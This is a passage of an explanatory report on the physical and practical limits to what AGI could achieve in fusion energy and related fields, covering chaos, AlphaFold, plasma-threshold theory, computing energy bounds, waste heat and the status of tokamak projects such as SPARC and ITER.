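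Chaos, as in Amodei's example of three bodies, limits prediction in a different way, because small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, the mathematical constant e. If a forecaster starts with an error ε and can tolerate an error Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

T = τ × ln(Δ/ε)

where τ is the Lyapunov time and ln is the natural logarithm. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely divides ε by a million. Since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, the forecast lasts about 14 Lyapunov times longer. Another 14 would take another millionfold improvement, or a trillionfold in total.

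Extra precision extends forecasts much further in some systems than in others. The orbits of the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of around five million years, so the extra precision would extend forecasts by about 70 million years. If the swirls in a hot, turbulent gas had a Lyapunov time of ten microseconds, the same improvement would add only about a seventh of a millisecond. A smarter forecaster with the same measurements couldn't do any better, because the error comes from the measurements themselves.

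Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who studies simple programs with complicated behavior, argues for a still more general limit in *Can AI Solve Science?* He thinks many natural processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no shortcut will reveal the outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. AI would face this limit just as people do. His argument depends on a principle that he proposed himself and that nobody has proved in general, but it describes the problem well. Even if the basic laws are simple, working out what they imply can take an enormous amount of computation.

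### Why approximations often work

These limits apply to exact answers, and engineers seldom need those. Nobody tracks every molecule of air to calculate the lift on a wing.

Almost none of the 2^300 states that 300 particles could be in ever occur in an ordinary material. Particles mostly affect their neighbors, so a good approximation can ignore nearly all of these states. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density at each point in space. On a grid with 100 points in each direction, that density takes a million numbers to describe, no matter how many electrons there are. Chemists now routinely use this approach, called density functional theory, to calculate the properties of new molecules and materials.

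Chaos also matters less when only an average is needed. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a certain day next July, but can say with confidence that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a reactor designer needs to know how quickly heat leaks out on average, not where each swirl will go. Engineers can also use control systems that keep measuring and correcting, as fusion experiments do, so that they only need to forecast the next moment.

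Researchers who use an approximation have to find out where it fails. Nobody knows the exact formula that connects the density of electrons to their energy, so chemists choose among many approximate formulas, several of which contain numbers adjusted to match experiments. These formulas work well for most ordinary molecules but badly for some materials in which electrons strongly influence one another, including the high-temperature superconductors. Researchers can check an approximation against a more exact calculation when the system is small, but for a large system the only check may be an experiment, which is Kelly's point about simulated cells.

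The laws of physics also don't specify the starting conditions. No equation gives the order of the letters in a person's DNA, which proteins a liver cell contains, or how much damage forty years of life have done to an artery. These are results of history, so someone has to measure them. Fusion has less of this problem than medicine because engineers choose a reactor's materials and shape, although real steel still contains flaws that aren't in the design.

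AGI could therefore make many experiments unnecessary wherever good approximations exist and the starting point is well known. Protein folding is a good test of this because both Kelly and Yudkowsky wrote about it.

### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, finding that shape meant growing crystals of the protein and studying how they scattered X-rays. This could take months or years for one protein, and some proteins never formed usable crystals.

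In 2020 Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, entered its program AlphaFold in a contest to predict protein shapes that other laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error smaller than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind and its partners later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one that biologists had catalogued.

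Protein structure prediction weakens the strong form of the case against thinkism. In his 2008 post, Kelly mentioned protein folding as part of a fantasy, but a computer can now predict the shapes of most proteins in minutes. Many biologists now start with a prediction where they would once have started with an experiment.

AlphaFold, however, learned to predict protein shapes from data biologists had already collected, not from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on around 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. The program also uses huge collections of genetic data, gathered for other reasons, to compare the amino acids of related proteins in different species. If two positions along the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

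AlphaFold predicted more than a thousand protein structures for every measured one it learned from. Thought can replace many experiments if people have already done many similar ones and recorded the results in the same format. An AGI might have needed fewer examples than AlphaFold did, but no one knows how many fewer.

AlphaFold usually predicts one fixed shape for a protein, although many proteins change shape as they work, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. A shape can suggest where a drug might attach, but it doesn't show whether the drug will help a patient. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 known protein structures. There is no comparable archive of treatments for aging, with their measured effects on human lifespan, on which to train a similar program.

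### The plasma threshold

A recent result in fusion research comes closer to calculating an answer from physical laws. Fusion fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from their nuclei. The most common fusion experiment, the tokamak, is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields. According to *When heat transport flips* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2026), researchers at the institute's ASDEX tokamak discovered in 1982 that a plasma can switch within milliseconds to a state that keeps heat in much better. They named this state high-confinement mode, or H-mode. The switch happens only when the heating power exceeds a threshold, which nobody could derive from theory for more than forty years.

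Instead, physicists fitted a formula to measurements from existing machines. In this formula, the required power grows with the plasma's density, its surface area and the strength of the magnetic field. The formula works reasonably well at high density, but it doesn't explain why the required power rises again when the density gets too low, or why reversing the magnetic field can double it.

*Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks* (De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues, *Physical Review Letters*, 2026) offers an explanation for both. The team, at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, first simulated a tokamak about half the size of EPFL's own machine, using equations that treat the plasma as a fluid. When they raised the heating by 40 percent, the plasma switched. It held its heat about twice as long as before at first, then settled at about 1.5 times as long. With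 the magnetic field reversed, the same increase was not enough, and the plasma switched only at a higher power.

The team could also change the simulated plasma in ways that no experimenter can change a real one. When they removed the average flow around the edge from the equations, large heat losses returned at once. When they removed the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, the plasma never entered H-mode. Together these tests support the idea that turbulence at the edge creates a flow that pulls the turbulent swirls apart, and that this process strengthens itself once the edge is hot enough.

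From this mechanism they derived a formula for the threshold at high density:

power ∝ a × R^1.1 × B^0.6 × n^1.05

Here a and R are the smaller and larger radii of the doughnut, B is the magnetic field and n is the density. The full version also includes the purity of the plasma, the mass of the fuel nuclei and the twist of the magnetic field. The exponents come from theory alone, but De Lucca and colleagues had to fit constants to measured thresholds to set the overall scale.

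Those measurements came from decades of experiments. *Power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks from first principles*, a slide presentation by De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues, shows that the team's main comparison used six tokamaks in Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan. With one fitted constant, the new formula accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the measured power thresholds, compared with 83 percent for the older formula. The team took a second constant from machines with metal walls, and compared the low-density formula with results from EPFL's tokamak and a German one.

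The fitted constants make a large practical difference. With them, the theory predicts that ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, needs at least 43 ± 11 megawatts to reach H-mode at full field, and it should have 73 available. If both constants had been exactly 1, a natural first guess for such factors, the prediction would have been about 108 megawatts, and ITER would have seemed unable to reach H-mode at full field. For SPARC, a smaller American tokamak with a stronger field, the fitted theory predicts a minimum of 26 ± 7 megawatts, and the planned capacity is 25.

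The exponents are impressive because De Lucca and colleagues didn't adjust them to fit. *L-H threshold scaling for metal wall tokamaks* contains a newer formula in which the threshold power grows as density^1.08 and magnetic field^0.58, very close to the theory. The agreement is worse for heavier forms of hydrogen, which lower the threshold at high density more than the theory predicts. The team also did not simulate the low-density case. And they knew the measured trends when they chose their approximations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for a new machine would be.

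Lee (2026) reported the result in November in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, and was more careful than the headline, saying that the predictions for ITER and SPARC depend on the model being valid. Another group, at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, has a related explanation for the effect of the field's direction. In its *The edge decides*, the turbulence also creates the flow that suppresses it, but does so efficiently only when the field points in one direction. De Lucca and colleagues think this kind of analysis leaves out a necessary ingredient, collisions between particles. Measurements in real plasmas will be needed to help decide between the two explanations.

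With a great deal of thought and computing, an AGI in 1982 might have found the exponents decades before physicists did, because the basic fluid equations were already known. Finding the constants required measurements, but probably not forty years of them. Confidence in the theory would have been harder to get, since nobody could have known that it worked for both large and small machines until somebody had built both.

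### When checking is cheap

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a proof, for one special class of shapes, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

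Few scientific results are easier to verify than a Lean proof. Anyone can download it and run the check without trusting OpenAI or understanding how the model found the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because the check would also pass for a valid proof of a different theorem. People have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs themselves. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), a report by The Next Web, notes OpenAI's warning that these could contain errors. The model wrote all 722 manuscripts, but not all of their results have been independently confirmed.

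Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to find a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

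If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude benefited from several years of laboratory work, and the discovery shows little about what an AI can find without experiments. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told it and when, and what it added. Anthropic and the group both have a stake in who gets the credit, so neither account is independent verification. To confirm the biology itself, another laboratory would have to make the enzymes and measure what they do.

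An AI can propose ten thousand enzymes almost as easily as ten thousand theorems. A computer can reject a faulty formal proof within minutes or hours, but a mistaken idea about an enzyme may go unnoticed until someone makes the protein and tests it. Software can do part of this testing, but only after researchers have measured enough similar enzymes to train a model, as they had for protein shapes.

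## Do the laws of physics rule any of this out?

Optimists point out that no law of nature forbids a 200-year human life, and some skeptics reply that physical limits make superintelligence a fantasy. But "physical limit" can mean several things.

A law of physics can forbid something outright, such as an engine that runs forever without a supply of energy. A law can also set the least energy or matter that a task requires. Heating a liter of water from 20 °C to boiling takes about 335 kilojoules in any kettle. A process can also take time. A three-kilowatt kettle needs about two minutes to do this, although a more powerful heater would need less.

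Arguments about AGI often confuse whether a technology is possible with how long it would take or how hard it would be to develop. Some optimists infer that a technology will come soon because no physical law forbids it, while some skeptics infer that further improvement is impossible because each improvement is harder than the last.

How soon a limit on matter would be reached also depends heavily on the assumed rate of growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate how much energy fusion could release from the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. That energy would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of use, but less than 150 years if use grew by 15 percent a year.

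### What nature already does

No physical law can forbid something that already happens in nature. Fusion, long life and artificial experience each have such a precedent, but each precedent proves less than an optimist would like.

Stars show that fusing hydrogen can release energy for billions of years, but they release it very slowly. The Sun averages only about 0.27 watts per cubic meter, while a resting human body gives off around 1,400. Even at the Sun's center the figure is roughly 280 watts, so a piece of the core as large as the plasma planned for the ITER reactor would produce about as much power as a strong car engine. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts, some two thousand times more. Such a slow reaction is enough for the Sun because it is enormous and its own gravity holds the fuel together. A reactor needs a faster-reacting fuel and some other way to hold it.

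In December 2022, an American laboratory fired lasers at a fuel capsule and got more fusion energy out than the lasers had delivered. This proved that a net-energy experiment is possible, but the burn lasted a fraction of a billionth of a second, so it didn't show that a plant could run for months.

Some animals live for two centuries or more. In 2016 Julius Nielsen and colleagues used radiocarbon in the eye lenses of Greenland sharks to estimate their ages, and put the largest shark at between 272 and 512 years old. Greenland sharks are cold-blooded, live in near-freezing water and take about 150 years to mature, so the bowhead whale, a warm-blooded mammal, is a better comparison for humans. Biologists have estimated one bowhead's age at about 211, so a mammal's body can last that long. But bowheads can weigh 80 tons, and they evolved their defenses against cancer and other damage over millions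 of years. Their long lives don't show that anyone could give an adult human the same defenses.

A long-lived animal can still age. The closest thing to an animal that doesn't age may be the hydra, a freshwater creature about a centimeter long, whose risk of death stayed constant through years of laboratory observation. It continually replaces its cells. A person who replaced brain cells this way might stay young but lose the memories stored in them.

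Dreams show that a brain can produce a whole world with almost no input from the senses and with little power, since the brain runs on about 20 watts. They don't show that anyone could choose the content. Some people learn to steer their dreams a little, but nobody can make a sleeper see a particular film from beginning to end. Dreams may also seem real partly because dreamers accept absurdities that they would notice at once when awake.

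### The least energy that computing needs

Computing has a minimum energy cost, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain it as heat:

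minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the result is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) states that modern computers use a billion times more, but it doesn't name a chip.

The best chips of 2026 come closer. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data center whose 40,000 Rubin processors can together do 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit calculations a second. That is about 7 × 10^−14 joules per calculation, or 25 million times Landauer's bound for one bit. This comparison exaggerates the waste, because one calculation erases many bits. If each calculation takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches, and each switch erases one bit, the data center uses between 8,000 and 800,000 times the bound per bit.

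That range of switches comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), which estimates how far the present type of chip could improve. A transistor working at Landauer's bound would make too many errors, so they allowed roughly 10 to 100 times more energy for reliability. They also added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. NVIDIA's data center would have to become about 340 times more efficient to reach it.

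A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backward, could in principle use less energy than this limit, because Landauer's bound applies only when a computer discards information. Ho and colleagues left such machines out because they would require very different hardware.

### Repairing a body

The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out a cure for aging, although people sometimes cite it as a reason that bodies must fall apart. Under the law, the total entropy, or disorder, of a body and its surroundings cannot decrease, but the entropy of the body alone can. A refrigerator makes its inside colder and more orderly by using electricity and warming the kitchen. Similarly, a body can repair itself by using energy from food and releasing heat and waste. Children build new, orderly tissue this way for years.

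The second law of thermodynamics permits a machine to sort or repair molecules as long as it has a source of energy and somewhere to put the heat. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that seemed to need neither. It guards a door between two halves of a box of gas and lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones through the other, so one side heats up and the other cools down. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, and that erasing them takes at least as much energy as the sorting could provide.

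The minimum energy needed to rewrite all the DNA in a human body is small. A generous count is about 37 trillion cells, each with 6.4 billion pairs of DNA letters, and each pair takes two bits to specify. At body temperature, Landauer's bound for erasing that many bits is about 1,400 joules, a third of a food calorie. A real treatment that used a thousand times as much would still need no more energy than a modest meal provides.

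The calculation leaves out everything that makes repair hard: knowing what the correct state is, finding the damage and reaching it without harming the cell. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that perfect copying is impossible at the molecular scale because heat constantly jostles the molecules. A body will therefore always acquire new damage, but it could in principle remove damage as fast as it appears, and no law of physics sets an age at which that has to stop.

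### Could hardware limits prevent AGI?

The best-known recent argument from physics is *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) by Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on less memory. He complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computing as an abstract idea when it is a physical process.

A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but they do much less to reduce the energy needed to move data, so memory and wiring come to dominate energy use. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) supports this part of his case. On an older generation of chips, fetching data from separate memory took 325 to 650 times as much energy as a calculation.

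Dettmers also argues that processors stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he thinks, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and calculations with fewer digits. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computing, and cheaper chips used to offset the rising cost. He expects that without them, growth will continue for one or two more years before further improvement becomes "physically infeasible".

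The newest chips partly support his view. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the power of one Rubin processor at 2.3 kilowatts. Combined with NVIDIA's performance figures, this means Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient in 16-bit calculations as the H100, a processor from 2022. Most of the advertised gain comes from using four bits instead, which leaves little room for further reductions.

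But a shortage of easy improvements isn't a law of physics. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, a vice president at the company, who points out that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of what their chips can do, so better software could get up to five times as much from the same hardware. Together AI works on this kind of software, so it has an interest in the claim. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also leaves room for energy efficiency to improve a few hundredfold, though it doesn't show that anyone can manufacture such chips at a reasonable price.

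The human brain provides a more basic objection. Dettmers argues that brains have reached their own physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support both her own brain and a fetus with a larger one. That limit comes from digestion, so it doesn't apply to data centers. A 100-megawatt data center draws as much power as five million brains.

How much computing a brain does is uncertain, however. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10^14 calculations a second, about what one gaming processor can do, would be more than enough for AGI. A commenter objects that such processors reach this speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, which are very unlike the sparse signals in a brain. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* uses a figure of 10^18 for the brain, ten thousand times higher. The brain uses several thousand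 times less energy per operation than Rubin if the higher figure is right, but more than Rubin if the lower one is.

Dettmers has predicted an early end to progress before. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, an earlier online discussion, quotes him as expecting computing to hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years". He could still be right this time, since his new deadline has not passed.

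His argument is mainly about whether AGI will arrive, and this report assumes it will. If chips stop improving too early, there may be no AGI to work on fusion or aging, but that isn't evidence about what an AGI could do if it existed. He also thinks each equal step of progress in any field takes exponentially more resources, so even a superintelligence would mostly fill gaps in existing knowledge. This is a strong version of the "fishing out" effect, and it concerns the resources discoveries take, not whether physics permits them.

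### When waste heat becomes a problem

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. For a world with today's industry, this hardly matters. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The time until energy use reaches some higher level is

years = ln(level / present use) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 180 years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in about six.

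*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates the warming from the fact that a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Adding 1 percent to the heat that Earth must radiate therefore raises its temperature of about 288 kelvins by roughly a quarter of 1 percent.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming | Years at 2.3 percent growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
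|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.7 °C | 180 | 6 |
| 10 percent | 7 °C | 281 | 9 |
| 100 percent | 54 °C | 383 | 13 |

The formula is crude because it keeps the planet's reflectivity fixed and ignores the decades the oceans would take to warm fully. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Such errors affect the dates less, because with yearly doubling even a twofold error in the heat shifts them by only one year.

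Forecasts of warming from waste heat are very sensitive to the assumed growth rate of energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, but they assume that all human energy use grows 15 percent a year, the recent rate for data centers. By their own figures, AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15 percent annual growth, AI would need about forty years to match all the energy people use now.

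Fusion is subject to this limit too, because it releases heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add less heat, mainly by being darker than the ground they cover, which would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Industry could also move into space, so the limit applies to explosive industrial growth on Earth, such as robots building robot factories might cause.

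### The limits that matter for the three goals

None of the three goals needs growth on that scale. If fusion supplied all the energy people use today, its waste heat would warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, as much as waste heat from the present supply does. Giving each of eight billion people a virtual world that used a continuous kilowatt of computing would add 8 terawatts, or 40 percent of present energy use. Repairing bodies might take hardly any energy.

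Other physical limits do affect the designs. A plant that turns heat into electricity can convert at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of it, with temperatures in kelvins. Fusion plasma is hotter than 100 million degrees, but the plant's steam can only be as hot as its pipes can withstand. With steam at 550 °C and surroundings at 27 °C, the maximum is about 64 percent, and real plants convert less. Heat also limits how much computing a brain implant can do, because warming the brain by more than a degree or two can damage it, but a computer outside the head could do most of the computing.

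The speed of light rules out a virtual reality in which people on opposite sides of the world interact without delay. A signal needs at least 133 milliseconds to make the round trip along the Earth's surface. Two people that far apart could share a convincing virtual room, but if one squeezed the other's hand, the answering squeeze would always come noticeably late.

For aging, and for most of what fusion and virtual reality still need, the relevant limit is how long tests take. Engineers have to leave steel in a reactor long enough to see how it weakens, and researchers have to follow patients through the years that a treatment is supposed to add. Physics sets no single minimum time for such tests. A stronger particle beam can damage steel faster, but nobody has an equivalent way to fit ten years of a person's life into one.

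## What does fusion power still lack?

Most fusion projects plan to use two heavy forms of hydrogen as fuel. Deuterium has one proton and one neutron in its nucleus, and seawater contains plenty of it. Tritium has one proton and two neutrons, and it is radioactive and rare in nature. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they form helium and release a neutron:

deuterium + tritium → helium (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

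The total of 17.6 MeV (million electronvolts) is about seven million times what burning one molecule of hydrogen releases. The helium nucleus and the neutron fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so the lighter one has more energy. The neutron has a quarter of the helium nucleus's mass, so it carries four-fifths of the total.

Many of fusion power's remaining problems involve this neutron. Helium nuclei are charged, so a magnetic field can hold them in the plasma, where they keep the fuel hot. Neutrons have no charge and fly straight into the wall. A power plant needs them to supply most of the heat for its turbines and to make new tritium, but they also damage the steel they pass through.

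### Why not use a cleaner fuel?

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they have to collide at high speed to fuse. Deuterium and tritium fuse with each other most readily. At about 116 million °C, a deuterium nucleus is roughly 90 times as likely to fuse with a given tritium nucleus as with another deuterium nucleus, and nearly 500 times as likely as with a nucleus of helium-3, a light form of helium.

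Ordinary hydrogen and boron would be an attractive fuel because they need no tritium and release almost no neutrons. But they fuse at a useful rate only above a billion degrees, where the plasma's electrons quickly lose energy as X-rays. By the traditional figures, a hydrogen-boron plasma at its best temperature produces only about 0.6 times as much fusion power as it loses this way, compared with about 5 times for deuterium and helium-3 and about 140 times for deuterium and tritium. Newer measurements raise the hydrogen-boron ratio to around 1, which leaves no power to cover the plasma's other losses.

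One possible solution is to heat the nuclei while keeping the electrons cool. In a 1995 doctoral thesis at MIT, Todd Rider calculated how much power this would take. Particles in a plasma bounce off one another far more often than they fuse, and each collision helps to even out their energies, so a plant would have to keep taking energy from the electrons and returning it to the nuclei. Rider found that for hydrogen-boron this would take more power than the fusion supplied, unless someone found a way to recycle it with almost no loss. An AGI could look for such a way, but nobody knows whether one exists.

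A mix of deuterium and helium-3 passes Rider's test, but by a much smaller margin than deuterium and tritium. It still produces some neutrons, because some of the deuterium fuses with itself.

### Density, temperature and time

A fusion plasma keeps itself hot if its helium nuclei heat it as fast as heat leaks out. Fusion heating grows with the square of the density, since twice as many nuclei have twice as many partners to hit. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees it also grows roughly with the square of the temperature. The heat stored in the plasma grows only in proportion to density times temperature. Dividing it by the confinement time, which measures how slowly heat leaks out, gives the rate of loss. Setting the heating equal to the loss leads to a single condition:

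n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10^21

n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter, T is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (1,000 electronvolts is 11.6 million °C), and τ is the confinement time in seconds. Physicists call the left side the triple product.

For example, a tokamak might hold fuel with 10^20 nuclei per cubic meter, about 250,000 times thinner than air. At a temperature of 15 thousand electronvolts, or about 170 million °C, it would need a confinement time of two seconds. A laser experiment squeezes the fuel to more than 100 billion times that density, so it needs less than a billionth of a second. The best tokamaks have come within a few times of the required triple product, mostly because they were built larger or with stronger magnets.

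### From gain to electricity

In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. In April 2025, a shot using 2.08 megajoules of laser energy released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of just over 4.

The lasers themselves used far more energy. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) puts their electricity use at 422 megajoules, while the laboratory's usual figure is about 300. The 2022 shot released fusion energy equal to about 1 percent or less of that electricity, and the better shot at most 3 percent. A power plant would lose more than half of that energy when converting it to electricity.

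NIF exists mainly for weapons research, and its builders didn't choose its lasers for efficiency. With lasers like NIF's and turbines that convert 40 percent of the heat into electricity, a plant would need a gain of about 370 just to power itself. With lasers that were 15 percent efficient, a gain of 17 would be enough. The plant would also have to fire its lasers about ten times a second, day and night, whereas NIF fires a few times a day at most.

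Pacific Fusion, an American company, is building a machine in New Mexico that compresses fuel with pulses of electric current. By 2030, it aims to release more fusion energy in a shot than the whole machine stores beforehand, which it calls net facility gain. This is harder than achieving gain in the fuel, and nobody has done it. Reaching this goal would still fall short of producing net electricity, because the company would also have to convert the heat into electricity and recharge the machine.

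Tokamaks face a similar gap. Suppose a tokamak plant delivers 50 megawatts of heat to its plasma, using heaters that are 40 percent efficient, and uses another 80 megawatts for magnets, pumps and refrigeration. The plant draws 205 megawatts in all. If its turbines convert 40 percent of the heat that comes out, a Q of 1 yields 40 megawatts of electricity. A Q of 10 yields 220, barely more than the plant uses, while a Q of 25 yields 520 and leaves 315 to sell.

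A high Q also changes how the plasma behaves. At a Q of 5, the helium nuclei heat the plasma as much as the outside heaters do, and at a Q of 10 they supply two-thirds of the heating. Operators can turn a heater down, but they have much less direct control over heat from the fusion reactions. No tokamak has reached either level. The Joint European Torus (JET), near Oxford, came closest, reaching a Q of 0.67 in 1997.

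### Where the main machines stand

SPARC may be the first tokamak to pass a Q of 1. It is being built by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company that grew out of MIT in 2018. SPARC's magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which carry very large currents without resistance and can produce stronger fields than older superconductors. Stronger fields allow a smaller machine. According to IET's *First component installed in commercial fusion plant ahead of 2027 energy generation*, SPARC could produce up to 140 megawatts of fusion power in ten-second bursts. SPARC is an experiment with no turbine, although the headline calls it a commercial plant.

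In April 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems reported that both halves of SPARC's vacuum vessel and two of its 18 main magnets were in the tokamak hall (*Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done*). By late August the company had tested 13 of these magnets and found them nearly identical, according to its blog (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). At the end of September its chief scientist, Brandon Sorbom, told Khaleej Times that SPARC was nearly complete and would start in 2027 (*US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). A year earlier, Axios had reported that SPARC would be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup*), so the schedule has slipped somewhat.

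CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin if the plasma performs worse than expected. Shankland says the operators could reach a Q of 1 either by running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in its ordinary state, or by using a weaker field and switching the plasma to H-mode, which holds heat better. At full field, according to the threshold theory from Lausanne, the switch would take about as much heating power as SPARC will have. A weaker field lowers that requirement. Reaching a Q of 10 does depend on H-mode.

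ITER is much larger and should reach a Q of 10 for minutes at a time. Its reactor vessel consists of nine wedge-shaped modules of about 1,100 tonnes each, and installing them is on the project's critical path. In July, after installing the sixth, ITER (2026) announced that it expected to install the last by mid-2027, six months earlier than planned, because the crews had become faster with practice.

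ITER installed the seventh module on November 25 and 26, between two already in place. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026), a Polish account of the lift, describes gaps as small as 48 millimeters around a load that could swing by 10 to 15 millimeters. The crew kept stopping the cranes to let the swinging die down. Lowering the module 30 meters took four hours, and the whole operation took a day and involved more than 100 specialists. In 2023 the project had to remove an installed module after engineers found cracked cooling pipes and edges that would not fit together for welding. Taking it apart took about half a year. Better planning might have prevented the mistake, but it would not make a 1,100-tonne module much quicker to lower. ITER plans to begin research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039.

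Polaris, the seventh prototype of the American company Helion, fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes them with a magnetic field. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine can recover electricity without boiling water. Helion wants to use deuterium and helium-3 as fuel. In February 2026 it announced that Polaris had fused deuterium with tritium and had reached 150 million °C. Helion thinks a power plant needs 200 million. The company had once expected Polaris to produce net electricity in 2024, but neither result shows that it has. Helion has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from a later machine in 2028.

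*Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a July report from the European Union's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, counts 42 active fusion devices in the five leading programs. No one has shown that any of them could work as a complete power plant. A plant needs a well-controlled plasma, a wall that lasts and a supply of tritium. Reasoning could help with each to a different degree.

### Controlling the plasma

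Software has made the most progress in controlling the plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and EPFL showed that an AI could run the magnets of TCV, EPFL's tokamak in Lausanne. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a reward for good results. They trained the program on a simulated tokamak, and it then controlled the real one without further training, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

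The researchers had to keep the program away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, or it might have learned tricks that worked only in simulation. The experiments lasted just a couple of seconds, and TCV produces no significant fusion power.

Simulating a whole plasma is harder. In 2024 DeepMind released TORAX, a free program that calculates how heat, particles and current spread from the center of a tokamak to its edge. It can combine AI models of different parts of the plasma. It can also calculate how a slight change to a setting would affect the result, which makes good settings much quicker to find.

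DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) announced in October 2025 that they would use TORAX to prepare for SPARC. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they plan to run millions of virtual experiments before the machine starts, search for the safest route to high fusion power, and train an AI that could help to control the plasma. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* gives the example of the AI shaping the plasma so that its exhaust heat does not overload any part of the wall. A manager at CFS says TORAX has saved the company countless hours. The partners have an interest in the project's success, though, because Google owns part of CFS and has agreed to buy power from its first plant.

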